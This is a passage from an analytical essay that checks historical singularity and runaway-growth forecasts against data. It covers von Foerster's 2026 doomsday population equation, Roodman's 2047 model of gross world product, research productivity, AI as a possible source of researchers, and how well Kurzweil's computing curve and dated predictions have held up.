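Adams's end date was twelve years away, as the memory account would predict, and his way of dividing the past also fits. He treats those 90,000 years as one phase, though he admits that most historians would see a break around the year 500, when monotheism replaced polytheism, and that the Greeks and Romans seemed to come close to a new phase again and again. Yet he thinks the physics of his own lifetime, from the dynamo to radium, may mark the sharpest change of direction the human mind had ever made. He even describes the illusion himself, writing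 that an ape looking back over its own past would also have thought its phase "the last and briefest".

The arithmetic has no scientific value, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. In months, the 300 years become 3,600, whose square root is 60, so the Electric Phase would last five years. In centuries, the same calculation gives 173 years. Adams stopped at 1921, but the formula continues after the four-year phase with phases of about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years. No phase is ever shorter than a year, so the series does not converge.

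The end date depends almost entirely on when the Mechanical Phase closed. Adams also considers 1870, which would have put the end of thought around 1890, long before he wrote. If the phase ran for another hundred years, to 2000, he calculates that the end would come in about 2025. He calls the difference negligible, which is true of the last phase's length but not of its date. He arrived at 2025, which looks prophetic beside modern forecasts, simply by adding a round century to the end of a phase.

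Adams is a flawed test case in other ways. He had a formula and one measured phase, but no list of events from which to estimate a trend. He also wanted to find a turning point. Hatch, in *History, Science, and Metaphor*, traces Adams's letters through the 1890s and concludes that he already expected what he found in the dynamos at the Paris Exposition of 1900. That November, Adams wrote to a friend that the period from 1900 to 1930 would "break its damned neck" if it tried to keep up the speed. Hatch also surveyed popular magazines from 1893 and 1900 and found that most articles on electricity treated it as ordinary progress. If everyone saw their own time as the climax of history, more of those writers should have sounded like Adams.

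Some of the acceleration he felt was real, too. He estimated that the power available to society had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900, citing coal output as a measure. People can expect the end of history too soon even when change really is speeding up.

The thirteen "critical transitions" in Richard Coren's 1998 book *The Evolutionary Trajectory* count against the memory account because their zero point is 2140, 142 years after the book was published. Modis refits them in an appendix, where he places the last two, printing and digital computing, 695 and 195 years before that date, in 1445 and 1945. But the list also fits Modis's S-curve, so it supports a peak in the past as readily as an end in the future.

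On average, each of Coren's intervals is about a fifth as long as the one before. If that continued after 1945, the remaining intervals would add up to about 136 years and end around 2080. But the individual ratios range from 12 to 31 per cent, which would put the end anywhere from about 2013 to 2170. The year of publication falls just outside that range, so the list is mild evidence that the end date need not be the time when the author is writing. The evidence is only mild because Coren lists a single transition after printing, and adding another, such as the Industrial Revolution, would change the result.

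| Author | Year of publication or writing | End date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1909 | 1921 | 12 |
| Coren, counting from 2140 | 1998 | 2140 | 142 |
| Modis's exponential, from 1995 | 2002 | 2020 | 18 |
| Panov | 2005 | 2004 | −1 |
| Schmidhuber | 2006 | 2040 | 34 |

Every author except Coren put the end date within 35 years of the time of writing. But four of the five published within eight years of each other, so only Adams allows a comparison across time. His wish for a climax may have influenced his date as much as his memory did, and Schmidhuber admits to a similar wish.

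A proper test would use chronologies published around set dates, such as 1750, 1800, 1850, 1900, 1950 and 2000, and chosen by a fixed rule before anyone looks at their spacing. It should cover only the last few thousand years, since authors before the nineteenth century did not know the Earth's real age. The researcher would fit a hyperbola to each list and plot its end date against the year of publication. If the hyperbola is real, the end date should be about the same for every list. If memory explains all of the acceleration, the end date should move forward by one year for each year of publication. If both contribute, it should move forward by less than that.

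Counting how many entries each of these lists has for the same century would be a simpler check that needs no curve. Under the rule in the worked example, a list from 1910 should have about 2.4 entries for 1800 to 1900, and a list from 2010 about 0.65. If later authors drop most of the nineteenth-century entries that earlier authors considered essential, but include just as many for their own century, the recent end of the milestone curve largely reflects how history is remembered.

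## Did population and economic output follow their predicted runaway?

Population and economic output offer a cleaner test than milestones, because nobody has to judge how important each event was. If the older estimates are right, both grew hyperbolically for centuries, and researchers have fitted both with curves that reach infinity in the twenty-first century. The best-known predicted date for population has already passed.

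### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The usual model for an animal population was the logistic curve, in which growth slows as more animals compete for food. The three thought people might be different because they can talk to each other and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming the limits of its environment. More people would then mean better technology, which would make room for still more people.

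In their model, the percentage growth rate therefore rises with the number of people, N:

growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

If k is 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate. Solving the equation gives a hyperbola, and the best fit to the estimates was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The value of k came out at 0.99, so growth was almost exactly proportional to population. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent.

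The .87 corresponds to 13 November, which in 2026 is a Friday and would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. The fit had a margin of 5.5 years either way, so naming the day was a joke. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not believe in the date and was using it to argue for population control. The half-serious paper said that technology would keep everyone fed and that our great-great-grandchildren would instead be "squeezed to death".

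The paper also claimed that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, the population hyperbola's end date does not simply shift with the date of the forecast, as the end dates from the milestone lists may. But the paper does not print the calculations, and Charlemagne had no estimates of world population in the year 800.

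### Ahead of schedule for thirty years

The table compares the equation with rounded United Nations estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Equation (billions) | UN (billions) | Actual population compared with equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% above |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% above |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4% above |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 12% below |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 72% below |
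| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 | 98% below |

For three decades, the world had more people than the doomsday equation predicted. Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*, a web page that collects the debate, lists two later notes in *Science* on how the prediction was holding up: the mathematician James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987).

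The equation was also more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). Scientific American's *The Prospects for a Stationary World Population* (1973) projected that the world population would level off at about 8.4 billion by 2100. The population has almost reached that number already and is still growing.

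The predicted curve rose above the actual population around 1993, halfway to the predicted doomsday. Some accounts, including RPI's lecture slides *modeling hyperexponential growth* (2018), date the failure closer to 2000. The gap was only a few per cent in the mid-1990s, so the date depends on how large an error counts as failure.

The shortfall appeared much earlier in growth rates. Between 1960 and 1974, when the population went from three billion to four, it grew by about 2.1 per cent a year, while the equation required only 1.7. Between 1974 and 1987, when it reached five billion, it grew by 1.7 per cent a year, while the equation required 2.2. So when Umpleby wrote that population was ahead of schedule, it had been growing more slowly than the equation required for more than a decade. It was still ahead because of the lead it had built up in the 1960s.

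### Why the growth slowed

Population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year and has since fallen by more than half. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the approaching date, gives the standard explanation. The population soared because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, not because people were having more babies. Once more children survived, families chose to have fewer, and contraception and the move to cities sped up the change. Demographers call this shift the demographic transition.

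The demographic transition broke the feedback loop in von Foerster's mechanism. Technology kept improving and could have supported more people, but richer parents no longer used the extra resources to have more children. Population growth slowed without the world running out of food or space, whereas critics of the singularity often imagine such trends flattening as they near a physical ceiling.

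The 1960 paper said that halving the birth rate would hold the population steady. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for controlling fertility, and mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children as one idea then in circulation. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), and in most countries it fell without such taxes. The population is still growing because death rates have fallen too. The UN expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084.

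Even without the transition, the equation would have had to fail before 2026. By 2002 it required growth of 4 per cent a year, about as fast as any country has grown from births alone. By 2020 it required more than 15 per cent. If nobody died and a quarter of the population were women of childbearing age, each of these women would have had to give birth about every nineteen months to reach that rate. This limit on births was foreseeable in 1960, but it shows only the latest date by which the equation had to fail.

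The equation's record is a reason to be wary of a forecast that has done well for a generation. Its error shrank from 12 per cent in 1975 to 4 per cent in 1990, which could have looked like growing accuracy, but the curve was about to quickly overtake the actual population. Checking the equation's mechanism was a better test than measuring its error. In the equation, growth speeds up as the population rises, but from about 1970 growth slowed while the population kept rising.

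A new fit can always produce a later date. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, by the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, moved the predicted singularity to 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and output. Johansen and Sornette noted that population growth had peaked around 1970 but suggested in brackets that the peak might be only preliminary. *End of the world in 2026?*, a physics blog post with an interactive version of the equation, reports that raising k to 1.17 gives a reasonably good fit, with doomsday around 2100.

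### From people to output

The economist Michael Kremer gave the population loop a firmer basis in "Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990", published in 1993. His simplest model has two parts. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology A grows at a rate proportional to population:

growth rate of A = g × N

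The other part comes from Thomas Malthus. Land is fixed, and whenever incomes rise above subsistence, population grows until they fall back. Population is therefore as large as technology allows. If output is A × N^α, with α below 1 because the land gets more crowded, then

growth rate of N = g × N / (1 − α)

This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1. Kremer found that larger populations grew faster over most of the past million years. He explained the recent slowdown by letting fertility fall once incomes are high enough, so his full model doesn't lead to infinite population.

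His most original evidence was a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut off several groups of people from one another. If more people produce more inventions, the largest regions should have made the most progress. By 1500 Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The people of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. Five regions make a small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals. But the comparison doesn't depend on estimates of ancient growth rates, so it is useful support for the link between population and invention.

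Output can grow faster than population when people also get richer. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that from the year 1 to 1973, world output grew roughly with the square of population. Population and the surplus each person produced above subsistence both followed hyperbolas, so their product followed a steeper one.

Output seems to have kept growing with the square of population even after both left their hyperbolic paths. Population doubled between 1973 and 2019, so output should have grown fourfold. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate, world output was about $16 trillion in 1973, in 1990 dollars, and in 2019 it was about $74 trillion, a 4.6-fold increase. Comparing two dates can't prove that the relation holds, but we would expect this result if output left its runaway path because population did.

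### Roodman's explosion in 2047

David Roodman, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most thorough attempt to extend the output curve. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he estimates gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. A hyperbola fits the series well and reaches infinity in 2047.

Simple hyperbolas leave out plagues, wars and luck, so Roodman built a model in which growth tends to rise with the size of the economy but is also subject to random shocks. Each run gives an alternative history. In one, the economy explodes before 3000 BCE, while in others it has still not done so by the year 5000. Starting from the size of the economy in 2019, the model makes an explosion all but certain, though Roodman had hoped that randomness would make it merely possible. The median date is 2047, with a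 95 per cent range of 16 years either side.

Roodman's explanation is that ideas, unlike machines, can be used by everyone at once. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles the labour, capital and skills, output doubles. If it doubles technology as well, output doubles again, to four. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each input grows by four units, from two to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. In the next round it would rise 49-fold. This doesn't happen in standard growth models, because technology in them improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy spends on research.

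Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to one date and checking its prediction for the next. If the model were right, the actual results would be spread evenly across the percentiles of its predictions. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 came out above the 90th percentile, which means that nineteenth-century growth was far faster than the model predicted from earlier data. All four results since 1990 were low in the predicted range. Roodman acknowledges that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

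The shortfall has probably widened since. The fitted curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. A hyperbola through those two values gives about $79 trillion for 2019, when actual output was $74 trillion. For the start of 2026 it gives about $133 trillion and annual growth of 8.5 per cent. If the economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 2019, output is around $90 trillion, a third below the curve. So far, output resembles population in the early 2000s, which was visibly behind its curve with more than twenty years left before the predicted date.

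Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still gives a median date of 2047. He contrasts this "outside view", a forecast from the long historical record, with the "inside view" that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries catch up. He reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predicted distributions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because he fitted the model to the same history. In the step-by-step test, which is harder to pass, the model was wrong in the same direction for three dates in a row and later for four.

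The inside view also gives a specific reason to expect the break to last. Roodman's long record comes mostly from centuries when, unlike today, more output led to more people. Treating the slowdown since 1970 as one more fluctuation ignores what is known about its cause.

Roodman does not forecast infinite output. When he adds natural resources that the economy can use up to his model, explosive growth turns into collapse. He takes the hyperbola as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and may shoot up, crash or do both.

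### How much of the curve is guesswork?

Only the later parts of these series are measured. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BCE is four million people multiplied by $400 each, Maddison's estimate of a subsistence income. Until about 1800, output mostly tracks population, and the early population figures are themselves rough. Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled a widely used set, half-jokingly admitting that they occasionally pulled numbers "out of the sky."

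In "Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?" (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that population estimates for most of history before about 1500 are too unreliable to show that growth rose smoothly with the size of the economy. The data could fit another account at least as well, in which growth was slow and fairly steady for long periods and jumped a few times, above all in the Industrial Revolution. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson had already described history as a sequence of such growth modes.

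If growth rises smoothly with size, the curve has an end date, but if it jumps when something new comes along, such as farming or the steam engine, past growth is little help in predicting the next jump. Roodman's series is too sparse to distinguish the two patterns in early history, since its first two points are 5,000 years apart. For the later period, his own test supports Garfinkel's view that growth jumped, because three high results in a row around the Industrial Revolution look more like a jump than random scatter around a smooth curve.

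Garfinkel's objection mainly weakens the claim that twelve thousand years of evidence point to a runaway in the middle of this century. It does not affect the case for a recent slowdown, which uses the best data in the series, or show that a larger population never led to faster progress.

### Nordhaus's search for early signs

In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021), William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018, asked what the economy should look like if computers were about to cause runaway growth, rather than extending a curve. Such growth could come from demand if people spend a growing share of their money on the goods that improve fastest, because those goods would come to dominate the economy and raise its overall growth rate. It could also come from supply. If machines can easily replace workers, the economy can grow by adding machines, and a rising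 share of income goes to their owners.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Did Nordhaus find it? |
|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards the goods whose prices fall fastest | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Prices of capital goods fall ever faster | No |
| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | Yes |
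| Wages grow ever faster | No |

Even the two positive signs were moving so slowly that his extrapolation put a singularity about a century or more away. The demand result is the most informative because it explains how computing can improve enormously with little effect on total growth. When a product becomes very cheap, people buy more of it but may still spend less on it overall. Their money goes to things that improve slowly, such as health care, education and housing, and those come to determine the growth of the whole economy.

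Nordhaus's tests are better suited to detecting a gradual runaway than a sudden one. He used mostly American data from before large language models spread, and a machine that could do nearly any job would change how easily capital replaces workers. But his tests can be repeated each year, which makes them more useful than a predicted date in 2047.

### Could AI replace the missing researchers?

If the old runaway stopped because richer societies no longer produced ever more people, those societies would need another way to produce ever more ideas. So far they have moved a larger share of people into research, with diminishing results. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three fellow economists measured research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. They found that research effort in the United States had increased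 23-fold since the 1930s while economic growth had not risen, and that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

By their estimate, research productivity for the whole economy halves about every 13 years, so the number of researchers must double every 13 years just to keep growth constant. A country can do this for a while by training more scientists, and the world can do it for longer as China and India add theirs, but the number of researchers in a country can't exceed its population.

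*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by his colleague Tom Davidson, points out that in the most plausible models, ideas get harder to find and steady growth requires a growing population. These models are consistent with the steady growth of the last century, including the fact that the growth rate has not risen since about 1880. They can also explain the earlier acceleration, because if more output leads to more people, the number of researchers grows faster and faster, which allows a runaway. It is therefore consistent to expect slow growth under present conditions and to think that a new source of researchers could start a runaway.

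AI could be that source. A company that earns more can buy more chips and run more copies of an AI researcher. If those copies could do everything human scientists do, more income would again produce more inventors, as more food did in Kremer's model, and much faster, because there would be no twenty-year wait for a child to grow up. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

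A lot depends on whether AI can do everything. If AI does 90 per cent of the work in a research project almost instantly, but people need as long as before for the other 10 per cent, perhaps because an experiment needs a laboratory or a drug needs a clinical trial, the project becomes ten times as fast. It can't get any faster until someone automates the rest. At Bloom's rate of doubling, research would take about 43 years to increase tenfold. Growth would jump, then fade as ideas became harder to find. A runaway requires AI to keep taking over the remaining work and the supply of chips, energy and experiments to keep up. A later section covers whether AI is beginning to take over that work inside AI companies.

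World output shows no such jump so far. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund put global growth at 3.3 per cent for 2024 and projected 3.2 per cent for 2025 and 3.1 per cent for 2026. These ordinary figures do not rule out a later explosion, since AI could transform research for some years before it affected total output noticeably. But Roodman's model, as Davidson reads it, implies a 50 per cent chance that output will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043. To get there from 3 per cent, the growth rate would have to double more than three times in 17 years. It took most of the time since the Industrial Revolution to reach its present level, and it has not doubled in the last half-century.

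## Has computing kept to Kurzweil's curve, and did his dated predictions come true?

The falling price of computation is the best-measured trend behind the singularity forecasts, and the one Kurzweil's 2045 date depends on most. Performance per dollar is still growing exponentially, but the growth has not sped up as he predicted. In 2023 a thousand dollars bought roughly a hundredth of the computation he had forecast. His other dated predictions have a mixed record, and how many are judged correct depends heavily on who grades them.

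### What the curve required

On page 70 of *The Singularity Is Near*, a chart titled *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* shows how many calculations per second a thousand dollars buys. Kurzweil prints the formula on page 494, in the appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005):

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

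The rising part of the exponent is multiplied by 3.4 every century, so the doubling time itself halves about every 57 years. This is Kurzweil's "double exponential". For selected years, the formula gives these values:

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
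| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

In the appendix, Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expects $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023 and one cent to buy it around 2037. Around 2049, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, the equivalent of ten billion brains. In the 2001 essay, he had used the same formula and given the same three dates, but with a brain estimate twice as high. He had also predicted there that one cent would buy the computing power of all human brains in 2059.

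He was less consistent elsewhere. In the 2001 essay he also predicts that personal computers will reach brain capacity "by around 2020", and a list of his dates in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* gives the same date. For 2030, that list gives the capacity of a thousand brains for a thousand dollars, or 10¹⁹ calculations per second, while the formula gives about 3 × 10¹⁸. On pages 135–136 of the book, where he sets the date of the singularity, he expects only 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s. These figures differ by as much as a factor of a hundred. The formula is the fairest one to score because it gives a value for every year.

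Even with its shrinking doubling times, this curve reaches only about 1/40 of the 10²⁶ needed for a singularity in 2045. It reaches 10²⁶ three or four years later.

### How far short was computing in 2023?

Kurzweil's updated chart in *The Singularity Is Nearer* runs from Konrad Zuse's Z2 of 1939 to Google's TPU v5e, a chip for AI calculations, in 2023. He gives the Google chip's performance as 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ per thousand dollars. His old formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ per thousand dollars for 2023, 83 times as much.

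*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay published on the book's twentieth anniversary, puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 100. That matches Kurzweil's own data, which give a factor of 83, or 1.9 orders of magnitude. Adjusting for inflation narrows the gap somewhat. The new chart uses 2023 dollars, while the 2001 essay specifies constant dollars without naming a year. If it means dollars of about 2000, his $1,000 would be worth roughly $1,770 in 2023, and the shortfall would be a factor of 47, or 1.7 orders of magnitude.

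The result differs for other chips. The table uses figures from *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, and from the long technical argument in its comments. The number format is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number it multiplies. "Sparse" figures assume that half the numbers are zeros, which the chip skips but the manufacturer still counts.

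| Chip and price | Number format | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall from the 2023 curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 4090, $1,600 | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 210 times |
| AMD RX 7600, $270 | 32-bit | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 135 times |
| Google TPU v5e, estimated $4,730 | 8-bit | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 130 times |
| NVIDIA H100, $30,603 | 8-bit, sparse | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 83 times |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090, $1,600 | 8-bit | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 26 times |
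| NVIDIA RTX 4090, $1,600 | 8-bit, sparse | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | 13 times |

Every row falls short, by between 1.1 and 2.3 powers of ten. The same graphics card appears at the top and at the bottom, and only the way of counting its calculations has changed. (The post's own table labels the 32-bit speeds of the two graphics cards as 8-bit, which makes them look much worse at AI arithmetic than they are.)

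The lower rows, which use low-precision AI arithmetic, are the fairer test of Kurzweil's forecast. He said in 2001 that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed the simple calculations of a neural network, which he expected to cost at most a hundredth as much as those of an ordinary processor. Low-precision AI arithmetic is close to what he had in mind. However, these rows are not directly comparable with the older machines on his chart, which mostly worked with longer numbers, because a calculation with 8-bit numbers is much cruder than one with 32-bit numbers.

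The gain from using less precise numbers was smaller than he expected. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI hardware, found that chips run on average about 12 times as fast with 8-bit AI arithmetic as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The gain also soon runs out, since a number can't have fewer than one binary digit.

NVIDIA's next flagship graphics card, the RTX 5090, went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999. Its 32-bit speed per dollar was almost the same as that of the RTX 4090, released in 2022. Its advertised AI speed per dollar was twice as high, but that was because NVIDIA now counted 4-bit calculations instead of 8-bit ones, so a change of format looked like progress. Kurzweil's curve rose more than fivefold between the two launches, so the new card was further behind the curve than the old one by either measure.

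Chip prices are as uncertain as chip speeds. Google rents out its TPUs but doesn't sell them, so any price for one is an estimate. If Kurzweil used the chip's peak 8-bit speed, his figure implies a price of about $3,000, against the $4,730 estimated in the LessWrong post. One commenter there argued for using manufacturing cost instead, since profit reportedly made up 80 to 90 per cent of the price of NVIDIA's AI chips. That would bring the H100 to within about a factor of ten of the curve. But Kurzweil's forecast was about what a thousand dollars buys, and nobody could buy an H100 at cost. Counting only the chip is already generous, because many of the earlier points on his chart are complete computers, and a graphics card needs a computer to run.

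The investor Steve Jurvetson publishes another version of the chart, which he calls "the most important graph ever conceived". *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) shows a gain of 10²¹ in computation per dollar since the 1890s. The chart illustrates well how far computing has come, but it is a poor test of the forecast because he plots only the machines at the frontier and leaves out, as he says, thousands of points below the line. The recent points also come from chips designed for 8-bit AI arithmetic, and the last one is a prediction for 2026.

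### Exponential growth without the acceleration

Jurvetson advises assuming that the trend will continue for the next 20 years as it has for the past 128. Computation per dollar doubled about every 22 months on average over that period, and another 20 years at that pace would multiply it by about 2,000. Kurzweil's formula gives an increase of nearly 40 million times over the same 20 years, although both men are extending essentially the same chart. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the growth rate was really rising.

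There is good evidence that the growth rate of computing power rose during the twentieth century. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, charted 150 machines and found a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980. By the 1990s, computers were improving a thousandfold every ten years. These rates correspond to doubling times of four years, two years and one year, close to the three, two and one that Kurzweil reported. But the two charts are not independent, because Kurzweil lists Moravec's data among his sources.

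Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested the idea more formally in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used six long data series on storing, transmitting and processing information, most of them going back to the nineteenth century. In all six, they could reject a constant growth rate but could not reject a growth rate that rose over time.

A single jump would also lead to a rejection of constant growth, so that result does not establish a smooth acceleration. In *The Progress of Computing*, William Nordhaus measured computing back to manual calculation. He found a sharp acceleration around the Second World War, when electronics replaced mechanical parts, and average growth of close to 50 per cent a year from 1940 to 2002. AI Impacts reports a similar rate from Sandberg and Bostrom, who found in 2008 that processor speed per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years,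 or about 51 per cent a year.

Kurzweil's formula also averages 51 per cent a year between 1940 and 2002. It gives about the same total growth as Nordhaus's estimate, but its annual rate rises from 32 per cent to 80 over the period. A steady 50 per cent would have given about the same total. The choice between steady and accelerating growth therefore has little effect on a description of the twentieth century, but it changes forecasts for the twenty-first enormously.

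Since then, computing has improved more slowly than the double exponential predicts. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, took account of new types of chip and cloud computing, and found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly but that the decline slowed from the mid-2010s. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that AI chips were improving by about 30 per cent a year for a fixed number format, doubling every 2.6 years. The formula gives 114 per cent a year for 2023. At 30 per cent a year, the gain over ten years is about fourteenfold, compared with the thousandfold gain that Kurzweil, according to Fortune, told an audience would come from yearly doubling.

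A commenter on the LessWrong post, an AI researcher who used to design chips, did a simpler check. He used Wikipedia's list of the systems with the lowest cost per unit of computing power to work out how long each hundredfold improvement had taken. The last column shows how long the same improvement takes on Kurzweil's curve.

| Hundredfold gain starting in | Actual time | Time on Kurzweil's curve |
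|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 6 years | 7.9 years |
| 2003 | 9 years | 7.4 years |
| 2012 | 11 years | 6.6 years |

Computing was ahead of Kurzweil's curve until 2003. After that, the waits between advances grew longer, although on his curve they should have shortened. Three intervals from a Wikipedia list are weak evidence on their own, but they agree with Coyle and Hampton's more careful study.

#### Modis's objection and Kurzweil's theory

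Modis explained the apparent double exponential as the result of two S-curves, one for performance and one for price. A falling S-curve starts almost flat, so the price at first drops by a small percentage each year and later by a larger one. If performance rises by a steady 40 per cent a year, performance per dollar also rises by about 40 per cent while the price is almost flat, and doubles about every two years. Once the price is falling by 30 per cent a year, performance per dollar doubles every year (1.4 divided by 0.7 is 2). The doubling time has halved, but nothing in this explanation would make it halve again, and it will lengthen when performance starts to level off.

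This explanation fits the record since 2003 better than Kurzweil's does. Growth of 30 per cent a year is still exponential, though, and these figures don't show where it will end, so computing isn't necessarily near a ceiling.

Kurzweil's theory for the acceleration was the feedback loop described in the first section, in which growing spending on computers makes the growth rate itself rise. The 2005 appendix adds a second derivation. If W is the stock of knowledge, then

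- dW/dt = W gives ordinary exponential growth,
- dW/dt = W + W ln W gives a double exponential,
- dW/dt = W² gives infinite knowledge at a finite date.

Kurzweil rejects the last because matter and energy seem to be finite. He prefers the middle one, the double exponential, partly because he thinks the value of a network with n members grows as n log n, and partly because it matched the data. The mathematics is correct, but he chose the model in large part because it fit the data, so the theory gives little reason to keep it now that the data no longer fit.

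On Kurzweil's model, extra spending on computing should speed up the improvement in what a dollar buys. The AI boom has recently tested this. NVIDIA's yearly revenue rose with the boom from $27 billion to $61 billion, according to company accounts quoted in the LessWrong discussion. In the short run, the spending had partly the opposite effect, because chips were scarce and buyers bid up the price. Over a longer period, the money may pay for research and new factories, so the mechanism could still work with a delay.

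#### Can a new technology restore the curve?

The LessWrong post defends the double exponential. Its author argues that recent measurements cover only one technology, the graphics chip, which is now on the flat part of its S-curve, and that the next technology will return computing to the long-run trend. He expected price-performance to improve by closer to a thousandfold between 2023 and 2030, compared with roughly tenfold on an ordinary exponential. He did not want to bet against a curve that had held for 123 years.

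Kurzweil made the same kind of argument in 2001. He predicted that Moore's law, which he defined as the shrinking of transistors on flat chips, would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, would take over. He was right that parallel processing would become dominant. Graphics chips and then specialised AI chips took over from general-purpose processors, which is the kind of succession he described, although the new chips still use silicon transistors and did not restore the yearly doubling.

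Another new technology could still return computing to the curve, but getting there by 2030 from the AMD card of 2023 would take a gain of about 35,000 times, not a thousand. Even that would support Kurzweil's claim only if the doubling time then kept shrinking.

If computing per dollar instead grows by 30 per cent a year from Kurzweil's 2023 figure, it reaches 10¹⁷ per thousand dollars in about 2048, rather than in the early 2030s, as he expected. It reaches 10²⁶, the level the 2045 date requires, in the late 2120s. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ as the most likely range for 2045. That is a little pessimistic, since 30 per cent a year would give about 4 × 10¹⁶, but either figure is more than nine powers of ten below the required level.

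The total amount of computing has grown faster than its price has fallen, because people have spent more on it. The same essay cites a 2011 study by Hilbert and López, who estimated that the world's computing capacity grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. On these estimates, the growth rate rose, at least up to 2007.

Supercomputers also came close to Kurzweil's schedule. In 2001 he predicted that by 2010 they would reach the capacity of a human brain, which he then put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. China's Tianhe-2 passed that mark in 2013, three years late, on the standard test for ranking supercomputers. But governments can meet a supercomputer forecast by paying for bigger machines, and that would be much harder to keep doing for fifteen more powers of ten.

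### How many of his predictions came true?

Kurzweil's reputation as a forecaster comes largely from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, his 1999 book, which describes the world of 2009, 2019 and later years in detail. In a 2010 essay, "How My Predictions Are Faring", he reviewed 147 of the predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The often-quoted figure of 86 per cent combines the first two groups. Earlier that year he had divided the same material into 108 predictions and counted 102, or 94 per cent, as correct or essentially correct.

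Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted someone other than Kurzweil to score the predictions. He split the 2009 chapter into 172 claims and asked volunteers, mostly from LessWrong, to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with a middle option for claims they couldn't decide. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives the result as 42 per cent true, 46 per cent false and 12 per cent undecided. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 claims about 2019, and the result was 24 per cent true and 67 per cent false.

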